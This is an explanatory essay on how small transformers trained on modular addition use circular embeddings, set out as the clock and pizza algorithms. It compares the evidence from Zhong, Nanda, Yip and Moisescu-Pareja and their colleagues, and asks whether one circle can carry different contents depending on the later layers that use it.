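# Can one circle of embeddings carry different contents? The clock and pizza algorithms and consumer-relative content

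## Modular addition, circular embeddings, and the terms content, vehicle and consumer

The clock and the pizza are two algorithms by which a small neural network could do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 + 7 makes 4. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on this task and found that both learned to encode the numbers as points around a circle. The two circles look alike, but according to the paper, the later layers of one network add the angles of two points (the clock), while those of the other average the two points and work from the midpoint (the pizza). Philosophers of mind disagree about what would settle whether the two circles represent the same thing. Some think the content of an internal state, roughly what it is about, is a fact about the state itself. Others think it depends on whatever uses the state, in which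 case one circle could carry different contents in two networks that differ only in their later layers.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number n, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock n is 12, and seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, because 16 is 4 more than a full round. (Mathematicians number the hours from 0 to 11, so 12 o'clock becomes 0.) The same sum can be done by adding angles on the clock face. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 sits 270 degrees round from the top and 7 sits 210 degrees round. The two angles add up to 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, and 4 sits at 120 degrees. A full turn returns to the same place, so 12 doesn't have to be subtracted. On a straight scale, like that of a slide rule (a comparison from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025), 9 + 7 lands on 16, off the end,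 and 12 still has to be subtracted.

Zhong and colleagues set the modulus n at 59. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which had earlier worked out the clock algorithm from the weights of a trained network, set it at 113. The network receives each number as a token, a symbol with no built-in size, order or position on a circle. Before training, the token for 9 is no more related to the token for 10 than to the token for 50. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It first memorised the training pairs while failing on the others, but after around 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Memorising the training pairs could not have produced that accuracy, so the network must have learned a general method.

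Both groups used transformers, the architecture behind large language models, cut down to a single layer. The data pass through four parts in turn. The embedding layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (128 of them in the network of Nanda and colleagues) that training adjusts. Attention then combines the embeddings of the two inputs into one vector by taking a weighted sum. In a standard transformer, the weights depend on the inputs. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, passes this vector through simple units, each of which takes its own weighted sum of the vector's entries and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output layer, or unembedding, turns the units' outputs into n scores, the logits, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks. Model A has constant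 attention weights, so its attention in effect just adds the two embeddings, while Model B has the standard kind. They interpreted Model A as using the pizza algorithm and Model B as using the clock algorithm.

The circle appears in the embeddings. Write E_a for the embedding of the number a. In a suitable plane its two coordinates come close to

E_a = (cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n)),

which is the point on a circle at the angle 2πka/n, where 2π is one full turn. An embedding has 128 coordinates and a circle needs only two, so the circle takes up one flat slice of a much larger space, and there is room for several circles at once in different slices.

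The whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many steps round the circle separate one number from the next. With n = 12 and k = 1, this gives the ordinary clock face. With k = 5, each number sits five places clockwise from the previous number, and the dial reads, clockwise from the top, 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Every number has new neighbours, but adding angles still works. For example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 330, which add up to a full turn plus 240 degrees, where 4 sits. Some choices of k fail because they put different numbers on the same point, as k = 2 does with 0 and 6 when n = 12. This can't happen with the moduli 59 and 113, because they are prime.

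Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The 113 points on a single circle are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer scores barely higher than its neighbours. On a circle with a different k, the neighbours are different numbers, so when the output layer adds the scores together, only the right answer scores well on every circle. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. The embeddings also contained a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used, which raises the philosophical question of whether that frequency represents anything.

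*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition since 2022. But by a strict measure of circularity, Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only about 34 percent of their one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two, three or four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. "Robust" therefore seems too strong for the whole range of networks trained on this task. However, the puzzle needs only two networks with matching circles, and Models A and B both score about 99.8 percent on the same measure of circularity.

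### Vehicle, content, producer and consumer

A walking map with contour lines can illustrate what philosophers mean by vehicle, content and consumer. A hiker uses the spacing of the lines to judge how steep a slope is, since lines are closer together on steeper ground. A flood officer uses the height printed on each line to see which houses lie below ten metres. The vehicle is the sheet of paper with its ink. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, defines a vehicle as the physical state or structure that carries content. The content is what the vehicle represents, and philosophers usually specify it by giving a correctness condition, the condition under which the representation is accurate. For example, a ten-metre line past a farmhouse is correct if the ground there is ten metres above sea level. The surveyors who made the map are its producer, and the hiker and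 the officer are its consumers, who use it for their own purposes.

Correctness conditions matter because representations can be wrong. If the surveyors drew the ten-metre line on the wrong side of the farmhouse, the officer sends no warning and the house floods. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Shea (2018) treats it as central to the subject that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. He objects to any theory of content that leaves no room for misrepresentation.

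In the networks, the pattern of embeddings is the vehicle, the embedding layer is its producer, and the layers after it are its consumers. On Shea's account, a consumer reacts to the state it receives in a particular way without interpreting it, so "reading" a circle of embeddings means only reacting to it in that way. A consumer can also form before its vehicle does. *Beyond Neural Collapse* reports that during training the last layer usually becomes visibly ordered before the circle of embeddings has settled.

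Cartographers follow conventions and intend a printed map's lines to mean heights, and those intentions settle what the map represents before anyone uses it. Most people would say that the hiker and the officer have one map with one content, the heights of the ground, and that the hiker merely works out steepness from it. If so, two uses of the map do not give it two contents. We cannot assume the same of the circles, because the people who trained the networks chose the task and supplied the right answers but did not draw the circles. Shea argues that words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but that explaining the meaning of thoughts in the same way would lead to an infinite regress. Some content must therefore not depend on an outside interpreter's understanding. If the circles have content of that kind, something about the network must supply it.

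### Why resemblance is not enough

The shape of the circle itself is an obvious candidate for what determines its content. A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to represented items under which relations among the states mirror relations among the items. For example, distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. On the circle of embeddings, turning through an angle mirrors adding a number, including the way modular addition wraps around. Perhaps the circle represents the numbers because it mirrors them. If so, it has the same content in both networks, and the later layers play no part in determining it.

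The problem is that mirroring is very easy to find. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already stood in a structural correspondence to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. To see why, we can pair each pebble with a place in India in any way we like, then call two pebbles "close" whenever their places are close. The pebbles then mirror the geography of India perfectly, however they had fallen. In Shea's account, the Survey of India added a relation that people could readily use, distance on a sheet of paper, and matched it to one that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

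Even if we rule out "close" in this made-up sense and count only natural relations, such as real distance or angle, the same circle can still mirror several different things. Twelve points spaced evenly round a circle mirror the hours on a clock, the months of the year and the semitones of the octave equally well. The same points can also mirror different operations. If four points a quarter-turn apart are labelled 0, 1, 2, 3 in order, turning mirrors addition with n = 4. If they are labelled 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, turning mirrors multiplication with n = 5. For example, a quarter-turn (labelled 2) and a half-turn (labelled 4) make three quarters of a turn (labelled 3), and 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 when the count wraps at 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives evidence that transformers learn modular multiplication by this kind of relabelling, which turns multiplying into adding.

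Egan makes the same point when she writes that a set of internal structures will probably be structurally similar to "any number of external conditions". She adds that similarity, unlike representation, is symmetric. If the map resembles the hills, then the hills resemble the map, but they do not represent it. A theory based on resemblance therefore needs something more, such as use.

In a trained network, the embedding layer ties each point on the circle to one token, so the labels can no longer be assigned freely. The point for 9 might still represent the number 9, a rotation through 9k/n of a full turn, or a position in the plane to be averaged with another position. The correspondence between points and tokens alone fits all of these equally well. They differ in what a later layer would have to do to use them, which is why comparing the clock and pizza algorithms is useful.

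### Three separate questions

The question of whether the two circles represent the same thing combines three separate questions. Are the circles the same vehicle? Do the two networks use them differently? If so, is that difference in use a difference in content?

The circles belong to two networks with different weights, so "the same vehicle" can only mean the same type of vehicle. The circles match geometrically under the formula for E_a, if we ignore differences in their frequencies and in the planes in which they lie. A stricter standard would count two vehicles as the same only if later processing responds to the same features of them. But that standard defines vehicles partly by their use, which makes it hard to say that the vehicle stayed the same while its use changed.

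Whether the uses differ is an empirical question, and the answer is disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm, although they grant that the clock is possible in theory. If they are right, Models A and B are a poor example of one circle with two uses. The philosophical question would remain, because the two algorithms are mathematically distinct and we can still ask what the circle would represent in a network that ran one or the other.

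Deciding whether different uses make different contents requires a theory of content, because measurements of the networks can't settle the question alone. Four theories are relevant. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that the consumer fixes the content, which is roughly the condition under which the consumer's response to the state will succeed. Shea holds that a structural correspondence gives a state content when later processing is sensitive to the relations among the vehicles and the correspondence helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. Other philosophers hold that a state has content before anything reads it, because of its own structure or how it came about. Egan holds that the vehicles are real but that their content is a gloss, an interpretation theorists add to the computation to explain the capacity they are interested in.

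## How the clock and pizza algorithms each read a circle of embeddings

Both algorithms take two points on a circle and output a logit for each possible answer. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, while the pizza algorithm averages them. An ordinary clock face, with n = 12, is small enough that we can work through both algorithms by hand.

Let w be the angle of one step round the circle, 2πk/n, which on the clock face is 30 degrees. The number a then sits at the angle wa, and the formula for its embedding shortens to

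E_a = (cos wa, sin wa).

If angles run clockwise from the top of the dial, a point's first coordinate is its height above the centre and its second is its distance to the right. The number 0, at the top, is (1, 0), and 3 is (0, 1).

### The clock multiplies coordinates

The clock has to find the point at the angle w(a + b), given only the coordinates of the points at wa and wb. Two identities from school trigonometry supply it:

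cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each term on the right multiplies a coordinate of one embedding by a coordinate of the other. For 1 + 3, the embeddings are (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first coordinate of the result is 0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the second is 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. The point (−0.5, 0.87) is at 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock.

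For 9 + 7, the embeddings are (0, −1) and (−0.87, −0.5), and the same formulas give (−0.5, 0.87) again. Cosine and sine repeat after a full turn, so the formulas need no separate step to wrap the sum.

To turn this point into logits, the output layer has a circle of its own, with a point at the angle wc for each candidate answer c. (*Beyond Neural Collapse* treats these output circles as part of the same regularity as the circles of embeddings.) The layer multiplies the matching coordinates of the two points and adds the results, which mathematicians call taking the dot product. The logit for c is therefore

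cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. If the right answer is 4, the candidates 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1. The distance between a and b doesn't affect the scores, so 2 + 2 and 5 + 11 produce the same scores as 1 + 3.

Nanda and colleagues called this algorithm Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues named it the clock. A wrong answer that scores high on one circle can score low on another, as two of the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found show. A candidate 8 places away from the right answer scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 on the circle with k = 35.

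Multiplication is the hard part for a network, because neither a layer that takes weighted sums nor a single unit of the MLP, called a ReLU unit, can multiply two of its inputs together. Attention can, because it multiplies the embeddings by weights that depend on the inputs. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had four attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel. In each head, the weight on the first number was close to one half plus a term that rose and fell with the coordinates of E_a and E_b on one circle. Multiplying this weight by an embedding on the same circle gives products of coordinates, as the identities require.

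However, only two of the four heads computed products in this way, for k = 35 and k = 52. The other two mainly made the embeddings larger. For the remaining three frequencies, the MLP must have computed the products or something that serves the same purpose.

The evidence for the clock came mostly from the network's outputs. A weighted sum of the five curves cos w(a + b − c), one for each frequency, explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits across all inputs and candidates. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with this sum, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by about four-fifths. This is good evidence that the logits have the form the clock predicts, but weaker evidence of how the network computes them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier work left the inside of the MLP unexplained.

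### The pizza averages the two points

The pizza starts from the midpoint vector, the average of the two embeddings. Adding two cosines or two sines gives a simple formula for it:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the long brackets is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends only on how far apart a and b are, and it shortens the vector as they move apart. Geometrically, the line from the centre of a circle to the midpoint of two points on it bisects the angle between them.

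On the clock face, 1 and 3 sit at 30 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint lies at 60 degrees, towards 2 o'clock, and 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 9 and 7 sit at 270 and 210 degrees, so their midpoint lies at 240 degrees, towards 8 o'clock, at the same distance from the centre. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the dial, but both lie on the same straight line through the centre, which is the line for the answer 4.

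The answer has a whole line because halving an angle on a circle gives two results. The direction of 4 o'clock is 120 degrees, or equally 480 degrees. Half of 120 is 60 and half of 480 is 240, which are half a turn apart and so form a single line through the centre. Every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on this line, sometimes exactly at the centre.

Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and neighbouring lines are 15 degrees apart. The line for 5, for example, runs between 2 and 3 o'clock on one side and between 8 and 9 on the other. The points closest to a given line fill two opposite slices of the dial, which give the algorithm its name. To find the answer, a network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. With n = 59, as in the networks of Zhong and colleagues, there are 118 slices, each about 3 degrees wide.

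Averaging doesn't require multiplying one input by another, so attention with constant weights can do it. The later layers then have to treat opposite midpoints alike and double the midpoint's angle.

### How absolute values double the angle

Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|.

Write t for the half-angle w(a + b)/2, and L for the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). The midpoint is then (L cos t, L sin t). Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives

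|L| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |L| · cos 2t = |L| · cos w(a + b).

The approximation works because |cos t| − |sin t| and cos 2t rise and fall together. Both are 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. Repeating the step with the axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the other coordinate, approximately |L| · sin w(a + b).

For 1 + 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.75). The first step gives 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32, and the same step on the turned axes gives 0.61. The point (−0.32, 0.61) lies at about 117 degrees, slightly short of the exact answer of 120, and the nearest number on the dial is 4. For 9 + 7, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.75), but taking absolute values removes the minus signs, so the result is the same.

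The output layer then compares this vector with the point for each candidate c, just as in the clock. The logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

which is the clock's logit with an extra factor in front. The table works this out for five pairs that add up to 4.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Pizza logit for 4 | Clock logit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 60° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 1 |
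| 9 + 7 | 240° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0 + 4 | 60° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 + 11 | none | 0 | 1 |

In the pizza algorithm, the logit for the right answer equals the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When the midpoint is close to the centre, the right answer still has a higher logit than its neighbours, but by a smaller margin.

A network could skip the doubling and measure directly how far the midpoint extends along each answer's line. Zhong and colleagues report that trained networks don't usually do this. They also prove that any weighted sum of the coordinates of E_a and E_b that applies the same weights to both contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). This factor comes from the averaging, however the network doubles the angle, so they use it to identify the pizza algorithm rather than relying on the detailed wiring. Two networks with quite different MLPs can therefore both count as using the pizza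 algorithm.

The version with a few absolute values is also too rough for n = 59, where an error of 3 degrees is half a step. Trained networks use many more units. Zhong and colleagues traced 44 units that served a single circle in one network with two linear layers in place of attention.

Yip and colleagues explain how a large group of such units doubles the angle. Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, at some angle φ, and adds most to the logit of the answer at the angle 2φ. On the clock face, a unit tuned to 60 degrees would raise the logit of the answer at 120 degrees, which is 4. A unit tuned to 240 degrees would raise the logit of the answer at 480 degrees, which is also 4. If the units cover all directions evenly, their total comes close to an integral over a full turn, which has an exact value:

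∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos w(a + b − c).

In the network Yip and colleagues examined most closely, each unit's output angle was almost exactly twice its input angle, and the angles were spread fairly evenly round the circle. They confirmed the result on another 150 transformers. Zhong and colleagues had already checked the doubling by running every possible input, and Yip and colleagues added an explanation of how the units produce it.

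### Opposite pairs and accompanying circles

Two points on opposite sides of a circle average to its centre, which has no direction. On the clock face, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0). The other four opposite pairs also have this midpoint, but all six sums are different. A layer that receives only the midpoint therefore can't distinguish the pairs. The clock algorithm can, because it works with the two points separately. For 1 + 7 it gives 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock.

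When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. With n = 59, the midpoints of the most nearly opposite pairs lie only about 3 percent of the way from the centre to the edge, so a small error in the network can change the answer. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on a circle with a different frequency. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embeddings, but was 91.4 percent when they kept three.

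They also found extra circles in Model A that work best for exactly those pairs that the main circles handle worst. They call them accompanying pizzas. An accompanying circle has steps twice as large as those of its main circle, so a sits at the angle 2wa. The midpoint of two points on it is

cos w(a − b) · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).

The angle of the answer appears here in full, so the later layers have nothing to double. The sign needs attention, though. When a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, cos w(a − b) is close to −1, and the midpoint is long but points directly away from the answer. Reversing its direction corrects this, and the accompanying circle then contributes

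−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c)

to the logit for c.

On the clock face, the accompanying circle has steps of 60 degrees. The number 1 sits at 60 degrees and 7 sits at 420, which is the same place. Their midpoint is at 60 degrees too, and the reverse of that is 240 degrees, where 8 sits on the main circle. The numbers 2 and 8 both sit at 120 degrees, and the reverse of that is 300 degrees, where 10 sits. Both answers are right, although the main circle can't separate these two pairs at all. (With n = 12, the accompanying circle puts two numbers on each point and would be no use alone. With n = 59, every number keeps its own place.)

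The accompanying circle hurts when the numbers are close together. With 1 + 3, its reversed midpoint points at 10 o'clock, directly opposite the right answer, so the main circle needs more weight. If the accompanying circle has 0.4 times the weight of the main one, the logit of the right answer stays between 0.4 and about 0.7 for every pair, instead of ranging from 0 to 1.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated the accompanying circles, this formula explained between 97 and 98 percent of the variance in the logits. The effect on the finished network's accuracy was small. The three main circles alone achieved 99.7 percent, the three accompanying circles alone 16.7 percent, and all six together 100 percent. (The figure of 91.4 percent above is for the six directions in which the embeddings vary most, which apparently do not pick out the same three circles.)

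Accompanying circles mattered a little more early in training. After 600 passes through the data, removing one from another constant-attention network lowered its accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to make up for the weakness of the main ones, and that later training removes most of their influence. Even so, Model A's later layers process circles of the same shape in two ways, doubling the midpoint's angle for some and reversing its direction for others.

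### How Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart

Models A and B both add correctly, so we can't tell from their answers which algorithm each one uses. Zhong and colleagues instead compared how each model's logits respond to changes in the embeddings and vary with the distance between the inputs. Model A is the pizza network and Model B is the clock network, although a sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps them.

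Zhong and colleagues use gradient symmetricity to measure how a logit responds to changes in the embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how much the logit changes when each coordinate of the embedding changes slightly. For a sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c, they computed the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b and took the cosine of the angle between them. Gradient symmetricity is the average of these cosines. It is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and 0 if they are always at right angles.

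The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. In an ideal clock algorithm, the cosine is cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B scored 33.36 percent.

The high score rules out the clock algorithm for Model A but only weakly supports the pizza algorithm specifically. Model A's attention adds the embeddings with equal weights, so changing either one has nearly the same effect whatever the later layers do with the sum. Model B's score is lower, as the clock algorithm requires, but still well above zero, so something other than multiplying coordinates probably contributes to its logits.

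Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. For each value of a − b, Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs with that difference. They averaged these standard deviations and divided the average by the standard deviation over all pairs. The measure is 0 if the difference fully determines the correct logit, as in the pizza algorithm, and close to 1 if the difference does not affect it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

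These scores fit the two algorithms. In an ideal clock, the correct answer's logit is the same for every pair, so there is no variation to measure. Model B's score of 0.85 therefore describes only variation caused by the clock's imperfections, and means that little of that variation is associated with distance. When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

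The most detailed evidence comes from circle isolation, in which Zhong and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a single plane, leaving only one circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. They then compared all 59 × 59 × 59 of the resulting logits with each algorithm's formula. For Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 percent.

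The clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in a model that followed the pizza algorithm perfectly, because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Its 75 percent here is therefore unsurprising. The pizza formula's 99 percent is more informative, and is strong evidence that Model A's later layers treat an isolated circle as the pizza algorithm does.

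It is less clear that the formulas can identify the algorithm in a complete network. Yip and colleagues find it puzzling that supposed pizza networks produce logits closer to the clock's, and they attribute this to accompanying circles with twice the main frequency. A simple calculation supports them. If an accompanying circle had 0.4 times the weight of the main one, the clock formula would explain about 99 percent of the variance in the combined logits, even though neither circle uses the clock algorithm. Accompanying circles can therefore have little effect on which answer gets the highest logit, as Zhong and colleagues found, and still make a pizza network's logits look like a clock's.

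Distance irrelevance would not reveal this, because the correct logit would still depend only on a − b. Circle isolation avoids the problem by removing the other circles, but it tests the later layers on embeddings they never received in training.

The comparison of formulas covers only Model A. As the clock predicts, Model B's accuracy does not vary with a − b when one circle is isolated, whereas Model A's drops to zero at certain differences. But Model B's correct logits did vary with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but that its last step becomes unreliable when only one circle remains. The case for a clock in Model B therefore rests more on the absence of the pizza's pattern than on a close match with the clock's formula.

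### Attention, width and possible hybrids

To study networks between Models A and B, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate, which runs from 0 (constant attention, as in Model A) to 1 (ordinary attention, as in Model B), with a mix of the two in between. Yip and colleagues give the two ends the other way round. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers at random attention rates, first with a width of 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512. Width is the number of coordinates in an embedding, and the MLP grows with it.

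Among networks with circular embeddings, most had measurements that matched the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high rates. The change was fairly sharp and came at higher attention rates in wider networks, along a boundary close to a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a wider network gains more from its linear layers than from attention, because each attention weight is a single number however long the embeddings are. This fits the two algorithms, since the clock has to multiply, which attention can do, whereas the pizza needs only sums and absolute values.

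A network can learn the pizza algorithm without constant attention. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, and after several tries they obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which meets their criteria for a pizza. They also found a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention that later faded. The shift between the algorithms still occurred after several changes to the set-up, including smoother MLP units and separate embeddings for the first and second numbers.

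Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and these results describe only those networks, because Zhong and colleagues excluded the others when they located the boundary. Most networks with circular embeddings use the clock or pizza algorithm, but the experiments don't show that most networks trained on modular addition do.

Near the boundary, some networks had measurements between those of a typical pizza and a typical clock. Because the measurements change gradually, Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks may be hybrids, in which some circles are used in a clock and others in a pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) puts this more firmly, crediting Zhong and colleagues with showing that clock and pizza circuits can coexist in one network. A confirmed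 hybrid would test theories of content better than Models A and B do, because the circles with different uses would belong to the same network and come from the same training. But a hybrid could exist only if trained networks use the clock at all, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute.

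## Whether trained networks really use two different algorithms

The main evidence that Model B uses the clock algorithm was that it lacks the pizza algorithm's pattern. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that Model B doesn't use the clock. They claimed that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention learn the same algorithm, which starts by adding the two embeddings, as the pizza does. They reached this conclusion by grouping the MLP's units by frequency and studying each group as a whole.

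### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call a unit in the MLP a simple neuron if its total, the weighted sum of its inputs before the ReLU rule applies, has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where w is again the angle of one step round the circle. Training sets the angles φ and ψ, called phases, and they differ from unit to unit. One term depends only on a and the other only on b, so nothing has yet multiplied the two inputs together.

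Their theorem describes what a whole group of simple neurons receives. Suppose first that the two phases match in every unit, so that φ = ψ. The total then equals

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

The brackets contain the two coordinates of E_a + E_b, which is twice the midpoint vector. The group depends on a and b only through these two numbers, however many units it has. If we plot the two numbers as a point for every pair (a, b), the points fill a disc.

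If the phases vary independently, the group depends on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, so both embeddings are still available separately. Because the two angles can vary independently, the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, (0, 0) on the disc. On the torus they are at (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87), which a later layer can distinguish. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus onto the disc.

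A clock would produce a circle instead of either shape, because its attention would output the point at the angle w(a + b), and all pairs with the same sum would land on one spot. But the theorem assumes simple neurons, which have no term in a + b, and this assumption already rules out the clock. The argument therefore depends on whether the units of trained networks are simple neurons.

### What the trained networks contain

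Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Models A and B, which Zhong and colleagues had trained, and took one group of units from each. They recorded the units' totals for all 3,481 pairs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc, which nobody had previously described in Model B.

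For comparison, they trained two kinds of network without attention. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings before the MLP, so circular embeddings must produce a disc. MLP-Concat joins the two embeddings into a list of 256 numbers, so its units can weight each embedding separately. The points from MLP-Concat varied in four directions, each with about 25 percent of the variance, as they would on a torus.

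The combined response of Model B's units was also strongest when a and b were close, and it weakened as the distance between them grew. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as the distinguishing feature of the pizza algorithm.

A later comparison covered many more networks, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, while two appendices describe 703 of each architecture, or 2,812 in total. The larger number is more likely because the appendices are more specific and 703 isn't divisible by four.

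For each unit in each network, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pair (a, b) at which the unit is most active. A simple neuron with matched phases peaks where a = b, so the peaks show how well the phases match. The researchers then compared the distributions of peaks across architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

The paper reports several values for the distance between the two kinds of attention. The caption to the plots gives 0.0237, or 0.0181 when the centre of each unit's activity is used instead of its peak. An appendix table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same distributions. The calculation used random samples of 20,000 points, which may explain why these values differ from the caption's. Another table gives 0.0705 and 0.0520, but these measure how many steps each peak lies from the line a = b.

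The table below shows the appendix values based on peaks and the distances for the two measures Zhong and colleagues introduced. The scale differs between columns, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Networks compared | Where units peak | Steps from a = b | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
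| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.303 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.632 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two kinds of attention are much closer to each other in the location of their peaks than either is to MLP-Concat. The difference between them is small but statistically significant, so we can say at most that they are nearly the same.

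Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks with one, two and three MLP layers, 100 of each, and counted the holes in the shapes each layer produced. In networks with either kind of attention, the first layer mostly produced a disc, and later layers mostly produced a disc or a circle. At the logits, the points formed a ring with some thickness, because pairs far apart produce weaker scores. In MLP-Concat networks, the shape changed directly from a torus to something closer to a true circle.

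### Where the two kinds of attention still differ

The fourth column of the table fits the claim of a single algorithm poorly. On gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of attention are 0.775 apart, more than half the distance from either one to MLP-Concat. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed the measure over every combination of a, b and c, rather than over a sample of 100 as Zhong and colleagues had.

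They answer that both older measures only reflect how badly a network's phases match. Networks with ordinary attention range widely between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, and some overlap with constant-attention networks. That may be right, but it still leaves a difference of degree. Ordinary attention lets a network depart further from plain addition, and many networks do. The paper also contradicts itself here. Its main text groups both kinds of attention with MLP-Add as producing the disc of vector addition, while an appendix concludes that they are "far from vector addition".

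In another appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer units in the ordinary-attention networks are not simple neurons, because their totals contain a second-order term as well as the usual two cosines. This term is a cosine of an angle that includes w(a + b). A clock's attention would supply this kind of term, but they say only a few units respond to it, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication.

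A term that makes up less than 1 percent of the total variance could still determine the answer for nearly opposite pairs, because these pairs lie near the centre of the disc, where the two main directions contribute almost nothing. Something like this seems to happen in Model B, whose accuracy on a single isolated circle did not fall at any particular distance. A network that used only the disc should have failed on the nearly opposite pairs, as Model A did.

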